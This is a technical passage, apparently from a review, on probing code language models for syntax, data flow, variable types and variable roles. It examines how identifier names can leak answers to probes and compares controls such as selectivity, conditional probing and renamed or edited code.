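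The task on kinds of identifier is a name-only baseline. The model receives a single name without the surrounding program, and the probe classifies it as a package, class, method or variable. CodeBERT's score of 79.5% shows how much naming conventions reveal. Java programmers usually capitalise class names and often start method names with a verb. A probe for an identifier's role in a program has to exceed this score before its result counts as evidence of structural analysis.

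The results on wrong identifiers are more favourable to the code models. Karmakar and Robbes thought that BERT's English might help it with identifiers, but BERT scored only 54.6%, while GraphCodeBERT scored 71.0%. So general knowledge of word meanings was not enough, at least as BERT stores it. The code models may still have relied on word associations specific to programming. CodeBERT, which scored 70.5%, had trained on the similar task of telling original tokens from plausible substitutes.

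These scores are far below those that Troshin and Chirkova report for almost the same task. CodeT5 scored 62.2% in INSPECT and 95.4% in the earlier study. Karmakar and Robbes suggest that their version is harder because they had more data to choose from. The choice of hidden state probably matters too. Troshin and Chirkova gave the probe the vector for the suspicious identifier itself, whereas INSPECT used a single vector for the whole method, which one odd word may barely change.

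A probe could also predict complexity from length, since longer methods tend to have more branches. Karmakar and Robbes tried to limit this by asking for exact categories instead of estimates. They seem to have had some success, because PLBART was among the best models at predicting length but among the worst at predicting complexity.

### Rebuilding the syntax tree

In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) set the more demanding test of recovering the whole syntax tree, with its labels, from hidden states. Their method first converts the tree into a binary tree, then records the height of the lowest node that contains each pair of neighbouring tokens.

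Suppose that a block contains the statement `total = 0` followed by `return`. The four tokens have three gaps between them:

| Gap | Lowest node containing both tokens | Height |
|---|---|---|
| `total` and `=` | The assignment | 2 |
| `=` and `0` | A helper node inside the assignment | 1 |
| `0` and `return` | The block | 3 |

These heights are enough to rebuild the shape of the tree. The largest height marks the first split, which separates `return` from the assignment. The next largest separates `total` from `= 0`. The shape depends only on the order of the heights, which the names don't affect.

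The probe has to predict this order from the hidden states. It projects each 768-number vector *h* into a smaller space, using a matrix *B*, and treats the squared distance between neighbours,

d_i = ‖B h_{i−1} − B h_i‖²,

as an estimate of the height of the gap. It predicts the labels of the nodes by comparing the projected vectors with a learned vector for each label.

The data were functions from CodeSearchNet with their original names, 20,000 for training in each language. The table shows F1 scores in per cent. A node counts as correct only if the probe correctly predicts both its label and the stretch of code it covers.

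| Source of the vectors | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's initial vectors, without context | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| CodeBERT with random weights after the initial vectors | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 68.4 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8 | 64.6 | 78.5 |
| CodeT5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 | 72.0 | 82.2 |

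The first row is a control for names. The initial vectors identify every token, including identifiers, keywords and punctuation, but contain nothing about the surrounding code. Their score in Python was less than half of GraphCodeBERT's. Names are only part of what these vectors contain, so information from individual names can explain at most a modest share of the result. The random-weight baseline shows that mixing information between tokens without training doesn't help much either.

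RoBERTa's scores complicate the claim that the models had learned the grammar of programming languages. RoBERTa was trained on English, yet it scored 68.4% in Python, only about seven points below the best code model. It may have learned from English to group words around brackets and other punctuation, and much of that would carry over to code. Punctuation would then be a surface clue to structure, but one that has little to do with identifiers.

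The best results came from the middle layers and from projections with 64 to 128 dimensions. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the models store syntax in a small part of the space available to them. Among the probe results on original code, this one is probably the least affected by information leaking from names, although a test on renamed code would have made the case stronger.

### Control and data dependence

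Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, moved from syntax to relations between statements. Their probes predicted whether a statement follows another in the control flow, depends on a condition, or uses a value that another statement computed. They tested CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 on Java and C/C++, and three larger models (CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder and CodeT5+) on Java. Each probe was a small neural network with hidden layers, so it could compare two pieces of code in ways that a linear probe cannot.

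They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. With TP and TN for correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN for incorrect ones, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Scores for pairs of tokens in the same part of a syntax tree exceeded 0.7 in various layers and models. CodeBERT scored above 0.6 for both control and data dependence, although its training included neither. Control flow was the hardest of the three relations between statements. The larger models had no clear advantage and did best in their early layers.

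The study left the names in and had no name-only baseline. One of its own examples shows why that matters for data dependence:

```c
int sum(int a, int b) {
    a = a - 1;              // 1
    printf("addition");     // 2
    if (a > 10)             // 3
        return a + b;       // 4
    return b;               // 5
}
```

The five numbered statements form ten pairs. Two of the pairs have a data dependence, because statements 3 and 4 both use the value of `a` from statement 1. Now consider a rule that predicts a dependence whenever two statements share a variable name. It finds both real cases and adds two false ones, statements 3 and 4 (which share `a`) and statements 4 and 5 (which share `b`). Its score is

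MCC = (2 × 6 − 2 × 0) / √(4 × 2 × 8 × 6) ≈ 0.61.

If the rule also requires one of the statements to assign a value to the shared variable, it makes no mistakes here. The actual datasets contain longer programs, so these scores may not hold for them. But without such a baseline, an MCC above 0.6 is weak evidence that a model tracks values instead of matching names.

Another of the study's examples shows that spelling strongly influences hidden states. In a short function, the `a` in a condition is two steps from a neighbouring `b` in the syntax tree and four steps from another `a` in the return statement. Yet CodeBERT's vectors for the two `a`s are closer together (65.8 units apart) than those for `a` and `b` (85.5 units). Ma and colleagues argue from this that distances between vectors are a poor guide to distances in a tree. It also means that a probe could find some data dependences by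 looking for similar vectors.

Control dependence is less exposed to this problem. Statement 4 depends on the condition in statement 3 because of the `if` and the position of the `return`, and would even if the two statements shared no variables. A probe could still use shortcuts, such as always linking an `if` to the next statement, but these would not involve names.

Ma and colleagues caution that a low score may mean the information is harder for their probe to extract, not that it is missing. This applies especially to the larger models, whose hidden states contain several thousand numbers.

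### Relations between keywords and identifiers

Anand and colleagues questioned several assumptions behind the earlier work and asked which relations models fail to represent. They took 3,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, removed the comments and kept the names. The models they studied had between 110 million and 3.7 billion parameters.

Anand and colleagues first examined attention weights, which determine how much information each token draws from every other token. Previous studies had counted only weights above 0.3 as connections, which excluded more than 99.5% of the weights. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05. Even then, the best parts of each layer's attention matched only 30–40% of the relations in the syntax tree and about half of the links in the data flow graph. Connections among keywords and punctuation marks matched the tree fairly well, and connections among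 identifiers matched the data flow graph. When the researchers added relations between the two groups, such as the one between `if` and the variable it tests, the mismatch per token grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

For the hidden states, they grouped pairs of tokens into clusters that each contain a single label, then checked whether new pairs fell into the right cluster. This method does not train a classifier. The table's first three result columns show accuracy for data flow. The last two show accuracy at predicting how far a keyword is from another token in the syntax tree, averaged over five possible distances. All figures are percentages for the last layer.

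| Model | No link | Comes from | Computed from | Keyword to any token | Keyword to identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 71 | 94 | 93 | 71 | 61 |
| CodeT5 | 57 | 86 | 90 | 71 | 61 |
| CodeT5+ 220M | 69 | 90 | 88 | 65 | 67 |
| CodeT5+ 770M | 63 | 89 | 92 | 65 | 63 |
| CodeGen 3.7B | 63 | 86 | 92 | 57 | 61 |

The data flow test had equal numbers of the three kinds of pair. A rule that links identically spelled names would score about 67% on such a test, compared with an average of 86% for GraphCodeBERT and 78% for CodeT5. The rule would also make different errors. It would miss every "computed from" link, but probes of the models' hidden states identified about 90% of them. The probes did worst on unlinked pairs, which the rule would mostly get right.

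This is better evidence than the overall scores in the earlier studies, but it does not rule out a name leak. Different names can still be related, as `prices` and `price` are, and a classifier trained on pairs of names could learn to recognise "computed from" links between them. Anand and colleagues included neither a name-only baseline nor renamed code.

The results for hidden states support a weaker claim than their conclusion that code models fail to encode relations between identifiers and the syntax around them. GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 were about ten points less accurate when the second token was an identifier, but the two CodeT5+ models showed little difference and CodeGen did slightly better with identifiers. On a simpler test, which asked whether two tokens belong to the same small part of the tree, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy was almost the same for identifiers as for tokens in general.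 Finer distinctions were still hard to recover. When a keyword and an identifier were more than two steps apart, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy was between 49% and 68%, well above the 20% expected by chance but far from reliable.

A probe could predict even these distances from names. In `if is_valid:` the variable is two steps from the keyword, and in `if count == limit:` the first variable is three steps away. A boolean name like `is_valid` often stands alone after `if`, while a number is usually compared with something, so a name's meaning can hint at the shape of the expression that contains it.

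For most combinations of model and task, the method needed more clusters than there were labels. Anand and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode the relations non-linearly and that simple probes are therefore inadequate. The swapped links in the running example also imply that linear probes on joined vectors are inadequate for data flow.

### How exposed each property is

The table below orders the properties roughly by how much names could leak about them, from least to most. It includes variable types, which these studies did not probe (the nearest they came was detecting misspelled types), because Gorgone and Carcassi's later work targets types. Another recent probe study, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), covers variable roles.

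| Property | What a reader of names alone could get | Whether the studies controlled for it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | Little. Names don't affect the tree's shape, though they hint at an identifier's role. | Largely. Hernández López and colleagues used vectors without context as a baseline, and Troshin and Chirkova tested placeholder names. |
| Control flow and control dependence | Little. Keywords, punctuation and the order of statements are better clues. | No. |
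| Scope | Some. Names such as `i` suggest a variable with a short life. | Partly. Troshin and Chirkova tested placeholder names, but their baseline ignored names. |
| Wrong identifier | A good deal, from words that don't fit together and parameters that never reappear. | Partly. Word counts capture some of the leak, and placeholders remove the meanings but not the repetitions. |
| Original name of a variable | A good deal, from the other names nearby. | Yes. Troshin and Chirkova found a large effect from renaming. |
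| Kind of identifier | Most of it. Single names gave up to 79.5%, against 25% by chance. | The task used only names, so it measures the leak itself. |
| Data flow | Most "comes from" links, through the spelling match, and perhaps some "computed from" links. | Barely. Troshin and Chirkova's baseline depends on familiar pairs, and placeholders preserve the match. Ma and colleagues and Anand and colleagues had no control for names. |
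| Type of a variable | Much of it. Tools that predict types from names alone scored between 38% and 71%. | Not probed in these studies. |

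## Why leaking names weaken a probe result, and which controls help

Most of these studies left names in the code and did little to rule out a name leak. Whether that undermines a high probe score depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Names predict the property that the probe has to recover.
2. Hidden states keep information about the names.
3. A probe uses whatever information predicts its label.

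If all three premises hold, a probe could score well by reading names out of the hidden states, so a high score alone would not show that the model derived the property from program structure. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### How far names predict the property

Names reveal a lot about types, and repeated spellings reveal most "comes from" links, but names may reveal less about other properties. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* covers eleven variable roles, such as accumulating a total or keeping the best value so far. It measures average precision, which shows how well a classifier ranks variables that have a role above those that don't. A random ranking would average 0.045, a classifier that saw only names averaged 0.142, and one that saw the nearby code but not the variable's own name averaged 0.487.

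The leak also varied by role. For variables that advance predictably, such as loop counters, the classifier scored 0.363 from names alone, compared with 0.011 by chance. For variables that hold the latest value read, it scored only 0.011, compared with 0.003 by chance. These figures may understate the leak, because the classifier compared letter sequences and could not match names by meaning, such as `biggest` and `maximum`.

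Researchers can also design a dataset so that names do not predict the property being probed. Gorgone and Carcassi used random names in the programs of their standard dataset, so those names could not predict types. Researchers therefore need to check whether names predict the property for each property and dataset.

### How long hidden states keep the name

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so information about the original token remains unless later layers overwrite it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested how long this information lasts in 25 models, using ordinary text in six languages. They trained probes to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes were right 80% to 100% of the time in the first layers. Accuracy fell with depth, though less in the larger models that read from left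 to right.

The best objection is that information about the name may be gone by the layers where probes work best. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied words that span several tokens, as identifiers like `tax_rate` often do. In the early layers, the representation at the last token of such a word rapidly lost information about that token and the ones before it.

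Rizwan, Haider and colleagues traced word identity through newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026). At every layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the input token from the hidden state at its position. The token was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It became partly recoverable again in later layers, then less so near the output. Gorgone and Carcassi's type probes did best in a similar middle range, at layers 14 to 18 of CodeLlama's 32.

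However, losing a word's spelling doesn't necessarily mean losing its meaning. A type probe doesn't need to distinguish `total` from `sum`, only to detect that the name suggests a number. The erasure that Feucht and colleagues found may even be a sign that the model has combined the tokens into a unit with its own meaning.

A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues supports this reply. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a similarly worded sentence that meant something else. One similarly worded pair differed only in whether pizza boxes were open or closed. A vector that captures meaning should be closer to the paraphrase, but shared wording caused errors in layers throughout the models. The errors were most common in the middle layers, where exact tokens were hardest to recover. Wording can evidently shape a hidden state even when a linear probe cannot identify the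 words.

All three studies used natural language rather than code. Gorgone and Carcassi's probes read the hidden state at a gap in the program, not at a name, so the match in depth is only suggestive. The evidence supports the premise well for what names mean, but less well for their exact spelling in the middle layers. The weaker support for spelling matters for data flow, although a model could compare spellings in its early layers and keep only the result.

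### Why a probe may use names it does not need

A probe for a variable's type may use the variable's name even when the hidden states fully encode the type. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a general result about linear probes that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Ordinary training moves a linear probe toward this solution when the classes are separable. If some other feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, the probe gives that feature weight, even when the right features alone would give 100% accuracy.

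An invented example shows why. Suppose that a hidden state contains just two numbers. The first, *s*, is 1 if the program makes the variable a number and −1 if it makes it a string. The second, *n*, is 2 if the name suggests a number and −2 if it suggests a string. In the training data the two always agree, so every example lies at (1, 2) or (−1, −2). The widest margin comes from the rule

score = 0.2*s* + 0.4*n*,

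where a positive score means "number". Here is what the rule does with a variable that really is a number:

| Name | *s* | *n* | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | number |
| Anonymous | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | number |
| Misleading | 1 | −2 | −0.6 | string |

The hidden state contains the right answer in all three rows, but the misleading name outweighs it. If the training data had also included numbers with string-like names and strings with number-like names, the widest-margin rule would have given *n* no weight. Varying the names in a probe's training data can therefore change what the probe relies on without changing the model.

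A name leak weakens the evidence that a model represents program structure, but it is not evidence that the model does not represent it.

Program structure is by definition what stays the same when names change, so a signal that switches from "number" to "string" because of a new name cannot represent structure. One could still argue that a hidden state that predicts a type represents that type, wherever the evidence came from, and this may be all that matters for a tool that suggests type annotations.

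### Selectivity

The best-known control for probes deals with a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a flexible probe could learn a task by memorising words, whatever the model had represented. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. An identical probe learns these labels, and

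selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They applied this to ELMo, an early English language model, with probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer could memorise random labels for most words, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

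Selectivity does not remove a name leak, because random labels are harder to learn from names than real types are. A probe has to learn the random label for each name separately, but it can use the names' meanings to predict real types. If the vectors for `count`, `size` and `length` point in a similar direction, one set of weights will label all three as numbers. If a probe that used only names got 80% of types and 30% of random labels right, its selectivity would be 50 points.

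Li and Subramani's results include a real case of this. They also probed for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In English, the word itself usually shows its inflection, yet selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. Selectivity for the word's base form was close to zero, although the early layers clearly encoded the base form. A probe can therefore have high selectivity while relying only on the word, and low selectivity doesn't show that information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This inference is too strong. The representation may encode the property, but the word alone could also explain the result.

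*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises the control because it never gives one word two labels, so the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. In code, a variable called `data` may be a list in one function and a string in another, and structure matters most in such cases. Gorgone and Carcassi instead assign a random label to each occurrence. Their control probes score at about chance, so their selectivity is effectively accuracy above chance.

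Researchers could target the leak directly by shuffling the real types among variables with the same name. If `data` is a list 60% of the time and a string otherwise, a probe that uses only the name will score 60% on both the real and the shuffled types. A higher score on the real types would have to come from something besides that name. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a similar control for probes that rely on a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

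### Baselines that see only words

A probe must score higher than a baseline that sees only the names. That baseline needs to be strong, and a classifier that compares letters may miss similarities in meaning. Probing the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer, partly fixes this because training has already placed related tokens near each other. But the embeddings can still understate what a name reveals when the name is split into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into four pieces that mean little separately, so the model has to combine them in its early layers. A stricter baseline would run the whole name through the model without the program and probe the result.

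Other names can leak the answer too. In `for price in prices`, the name `prices` suggests a type for `price`. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) found that a token's vector contains a lot of information about the exact words around it, perhaps enough to learn standard probing tasks without any further structure. A bag-of-tokens baseline controls for this by giving a classifier all the nearby tokens without their order. If a probe beats this baseline, the words alone probably do not explain its score, but Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that strong baselines cannot establish what kind of structure a model encodes.

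An untrained model has the same design but random weights, so probing it shows how much a probe can learn without anything the model learned from context. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe still identified 96.3% of parts of speech. ELMo's own two layers scored 97.2% and 96.6%. Beating a fully random model does not rule out a name leak, because the trained model may have learned that `count` usually refers to a number.

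Researchers can also split the data by name, so that no name in the test data occurs in the training data. This stops the probe from memorising that `count` is a number, but the probe can still generalise from `item_count` to `user_count`, or from `size` to `length`.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information. Suppose that names alone reveal the types of 70 out of 100 variables and are misleading for the other 30, while the hidden states in a deep layer encode the types of only those 30. With four equally common types, a probe on the hidden states would get the 30 right and guess about a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of 47.5%. Subtracting the names-only baseline's 70% gives −22.5 points, even though the hidden states contain the type information that the names lack.

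Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the baseline to both probes. If *B* is the vector for the name and *h* the hidden state, the result is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is a probe's performance and the brackets join two vectors end to end. The second probe receives zeros in place of the hidden state. In the invented example, the first probe could reach 100% and the second 70%, so the hidden states add 30 points.

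If performance is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, the difference estimates

H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, h).

This is how much the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the property *Y* for someone who already knows the name. The subscript *V* limits the estimate to what a chosen kind of probe, such as a linear one, can extract.

When measured by simple subtraction, the information about parts of speech in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second, but with conditional probing it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, the information lost in the later layers was mostly information that the word already supplied, while information from context lasted much longer. A falling probe score can thus reflect a loss of word identity rather than structure.

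Conditional probing controls only for the information in the baseline *B*. If *B* covers one variable's name, the gain over *B* may come from other names nearby, or from a better representation of the same name after the model combines its tokens. For data flow, *B* should include both names and a marker of whether they match, because a linear probe cannot compare two concatenated vectors.

### Changing the names or the structure

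Replacing identifiers with anonymous names tests whether a probe depends on the words in them. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, ran the equivalent test on English. They trained probes for sentence structure on normal text, then tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many real ones but the grammar stayed the same. For one type of probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models. With BERT, this probe still beat the strongest word-vector baseline by 20.4 points, so meaning explained only part of its success.

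Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than the models. To find out, researchers need to both train and test a probe on the altered text, and the same applies to renamed code.

Misleading names, which conflict with what the program does, can reveal that a probe relies on names even when anonymous names don't. In the example with *s* and *n*, the probe failed only when the name was misleading. Neither kind of renaming rules out the possibility that the probe relies on other surface clues, such as a nearby `0` or a call to `len`.

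The reverse test changes the structure and keeps the names. For example, replacing `total = 0` with `total = "0"` turns a number into a string. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* includes 1,698 edits of this kind, each of which removes a variable's role, and measures how often a classifier scores the original higher than the edited version. A name-only classifier must give both versions the same score, so its result was exactly 50%. A classifier that saw short fragments of the preceding code reached 75.0%, and probes on five language models reached 81.3% to 87.7%.

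So the hidden states contained information about roles that was not in the names, although fragments of code accounted for much of the probes' success. The probes were also better at making comparisons than at assigning roles with a fixed cutoff, where they still gave 68% to 71% of the edited variables their old role.

Such edits work only if they come before the position the probe examines. In one layer of each model, probes at the variable's own position scored 49.5% to 59.4%, because the code that determined its role often came later. Probes at a mention of the variable inserted after that code scored 85.6% to 92.0%.

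### Two probes with the same score

Renaming can reveal a difference between two probes that look equally good, as in this invented example. Each probe chooses among four equally common types, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained both on original code, then tested them on the same variables under three sets of names. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
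|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 35 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 85 |

Probe A relies heavily on names. It also uses other evidence, since it is 70% accurate with anonymous names, but misleading names often override that evidence. It classified at least 35 of every 100 variables correctly with an anonymous name but incorrectly with a misleading one. As in Face/Off, missing information cannot explain those errors. If the misleading names caused them, most of the wrong answers should be the type that the name suggests.

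Probe A's 90% is therefore poor evidence that the model works out types from structure. To find out whether the hidden states still contain the types, researchers could train a new probe on code whose names are unrelated to the types. If the new probe scored close to 90% on code with misleading names, the hidden states would contain type information that Probe A did not use. If it stayed near 35%, the information would be missing or too hard for that kind of probe to extract.

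Probe B depends mostly on something that survives renaming, which is much better evidence that the model represents program structure. It could still be using nearby tokens, so it should also beat a bag-of-tokens baseline and respond correctly when `total = 0` becomes `total = "0"`. Even if it passes both tests, the result would only show what information the hidden states contain. It wouldn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its output.

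If A and B were data flow probes, B's scores would be far less impressive. Consistent renaming preserves the spelling match, so a probe that relies on it can do equally well on all three versions. Researchers can't remove the match from real "comes from" links, because a variable's use has to be spelled like its definition. But they can include overwritten and shadowed variables, where the same name occurs twice without a data flow link. A probe that only matches spellings would get all of those pairs wrong, so it helps to report accuracy on them separately.

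## Probes tested on renamed code

Probes A and B are made up, but two studies from 2026 ran similar tests on real models, one on types and the other on the roles of variables. In both, the probes did much better than they could have using names alone. They also made mistakes that a full analysis of the program would have avoided.

### Argument types under misleading names

Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 small programs and wrote each one in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. The names and values are random and differ between versions, so a probe cannot recognise a Java program's names in its Python counterpart. Every program contains two functions and a call with part of the function's name missing, much like this:

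```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 512
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_a` works with a number, so it belongs in the gap. The model processes the whole program, including the argument `n`, before it reaches a marker where it should fill in the missing part. The probes use the hidden state at that marker. One predicts the type of the argument `n`, another predicts the type of the result `y`, and a third predicts which function belongs in the gap.

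After training the probes on random names, Gorgone and Carcassi tested them on misleading ones. They renamed every variable to `var_` plus one of the seven wrong types, chosen at random (`n` might become `var_str`), and named every function after a wrong return type. The table gives the argument probes' selectivity (their accuracy minus a control probe's), first with random names and then with misleading ones. SantaCoder has 1.1 billion parameters, and both models date from 2023.

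| Model | Training code | Tested on Java | Tested on annotated Python | Tested on unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Java | 87 → 74 | 77 → 36 | 73 → 39 |
| | Annotated Python | 61 → 41 | 86 → 64 | 82 → 58 |
| | Unannotated Python | 47 → 28 | 83 → 48 | 84 → 61 |
| SantaCoder | Java | 87 → 71 | 68 → 51 | 64 → 53 |
| | Annotated Python | 48 → 27 | 86 → 70 | 73 → 48 |
| | Unannotated Python | 73 → 53 | 86 → 77 | 85 → 76 |

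The control probes scored at about chance, 12.5%, so the maximum is 87.5, and adding 12.5 to a score gives the approximate accuracy.

Unannotated Python is the most informative case, because Java and annotated Python include the types in the code. For probes trained and tested on unannotated Python, misleading names lowered selectivity from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. Accuracy fell from roughly 97% to 74% in CodeLlama and from roughly 98% to 89% in SantaCoder, whereas a probe that took the type from the name would have been wrong every time.

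The probes also worked across languages. A CodeLlama probe trained only on Java scored 73 on unannotated Python, and one trained only on unannotated Python scored 47 on Java. For SantaCoder, the scores were 64 and 73. Shared names cannot explain this transfer, and a probe trained on unannotated Python could not have learned what a type declaration looks like. Misleading names reduced CodeLlama's scores to 39 and 28, but SantaCoder's only to 53 in both directions.

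However, code contains surface clues other than names. In the example, the `512` assigned to `n` shows that `n` is an integer, and strings have quotation marks in both languages. The study has no bag-of-tokens baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the probes' accuracy such clues could explain. It is therefore good evidence that the probes did not need names, but weaker evidence that the models had analysed the program.

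### Why misleading names lowered the scores

Misleading names affected these probes, which is surprising. In the earlier example, where *s* stands for structure and *n* for the name, a probe trained on random names would use only *s*, so a misleading name could not change its output.

One explanation is that the names affect *s* itself. If a model combines all the evidence about a type in the same part of the hidden state, the `str` in `var_str` could shift that part towards "string". The interference would then come from the model's representation rather than from something the probe learned in training.

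The other explanation is that the probe was never trained on names of this kind, which all start with `var_` and end with a type, unlike random names. A whole program of such names might change the hidden states in ways that cause the probe to make errors, whatever the words mean.

The test cannot separate the two explanations, because every name that contradicted the program was also unfamiliar. Adding names of the same form that contain a neutral word, such as `var_river`, could separate them. Any drop between random and neutral names would be due to the unfamiliar form, and any further drop with `var_str` would be due to the contradiction. The test could also include names that contain the correct type. If `var_int` lowered the scores for integers too, contradiction could not be the whole explanation.

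With misleading names, SantaCoder's probe more often mistook integers for floating-point numbers, while CodeLlama's more often did the reverse. The probes still identified strings fairly well, but increasingly confused one type of list with another. Their mistakes mostly involved similar types, whereas a probe that copied the type from the name would have spread its mistakes evenly over the seven wrong types, since Gorgone and Carcassi chose among them evenly. Perhaps the names only made similar types harder to tell apart, or perhaps a name like `var_float` could make a probe misclassify an integer as a float but wouldn't do the same for a string. Counting how often the wrong answer matched the type in the variable's name would help to distinguish these explanations.

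### Result types and a stricter baseline

Predicting the type of the result is harder. In the example, the model has to work out that `n` is a number, that only `f_a` accepts it, and that `f_a` returns a number. This table gives the selectivity of the result probes, again with random names and then with misleading names.

| Model | Training code | Tested on Java | Tested on annotated Python | Tested on unannotated Python |
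|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Java | 91 → 80 | 45 → 25 | 4 → −4 |
| | Annotated Python | 84 → 77 | 83 → 69 | 20 → −3 |
| | Unannotated Python | 45 → 25 | 74 → 55 | 44 → 32 |
| SantaCoder | Java | 83 → 72 | 70 → 54 | 15 → 2 |
| | Annotated Python | 77 → 53 | 79 → 68 | 17 → −2 |
| | Unannotated Python | 53 → 27 | 54 → 39 | 40 → 32 |

(The 91 exceeds the supposed maximum of 87.5, so either the control probe scored below chance or the figure is wrong.)

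In Java and annotated Python, the type of `y` is written next to it, as in Java's `int y`, so the high scores do not show that the models inferred anything. Only unannotated Python requires the models to infer the type, and the scores there were 44 and 40.

Whether those scores are good depends on the baseline. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave language models lists that paired items with words, then asked for the word that went with one item. The pairings were random, so the answer could not be predicted from an item's name. One version had 25 possible words, six of which appeared in the prompt. Guessing among all 25 is right 4% of the time, and guessing among the six is right 16.7% of the time. In one model, a probe on the final layer scored 9.6 times the first baseline but only 2.3 times the second.

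The same reasoning applies to the result types. A probe that could identify the return types of both functions in the program, but not which function the call needed, would be right at least half the time. Its selectivity would be about 37.5, or a little higher if the two functions sometimes return the same type. CodeLlama's 44 and SantaCoder's 40 are therefore hardly better than guessing between the two types, and with misleading names both scores fell below this guessing baseline.

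The results from the probes that chose between the two functions support the same conclusion. Their selectivity can be at most 50. When trained and tested on Java, they scored 50 for CodeLlama and 47 for SantaCoder, but on unannotated Python they scored only 12 and 4. So there is fairly strong evidence that these models represent an argument's type without help from its name or an annotation, but little evidence that they represent the result of applying a function to it.

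### Variable roles after neutral renaming

A variable's role describes how its value changes over time, so it depends on several parts of a program. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* assigned roles automatically to variables in 126,926 files of ordinary code, using rules based on how each variable starts, changes and is used. For example, a variable that keeps the best value so far must be compared with a candidate and then replaced depending on the result. In a check on 660 variables, the rules agreed closely with human labels for that role (F1 95.0%) but poorly for variables that hold the latest value (54.9%).

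For the main test, the researchers formed 4,238 pairs of variables, one with a certain role and one without it. The two variables in a pair match in language and kind of declaration, and are as similar as possible in length, name and surrounding code. The probes use hidden states from five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers took these states at an extra mention of the variable, such as `print(total)`, which they inserted after the relevant statement.

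They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen variable that has the role above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. The probes' average score over roles and layers was between 90.6% and 91.3%, depending on the model. The baselines were again a classifier given only the variable's name and one given short fragments of the preceding code.

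The researchers then took 100 pairs for each role and gave both variables neutral names. On these pairs, the name-only classifier fell from 60.2% to 49.2%, confirming that renaming had removed the clues in the names. The code classifier fell from 74.0% to 72.3%. The probes lost 0.6 to 1.7 points and still scored 87.8% to 88.7%, so most of their success did not depend on the variable's own name.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. With a fixed cutoff for deciding whether a variable has a role, renaming changed the answer for 10.8% of the variables that had the role and 12.4% of those that did not. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the average of the accuracies on the two groups fell only from 83.0% to 80.9%.

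The test also left every other name in place. If `total` becomes a neutral name in the function that adds up prices, the loop still adds `price` to it, and the function is still called `total_price`. A probe could get some help from those names and from comments. Because the replacement names were neutral, the test doesn't show what happens when a name suggests the wrong role, the condition that hurt the type probes.

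### Changing behaviour while the names stay the same

The edited programs, in which a small change removes a variable's role, are a harder test. One edit replaces `total += result` with `total = result`, so the variable is still named `total` but holds only the latest result instead of accumulating them. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in more than 80% of pairs, yet they still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables.

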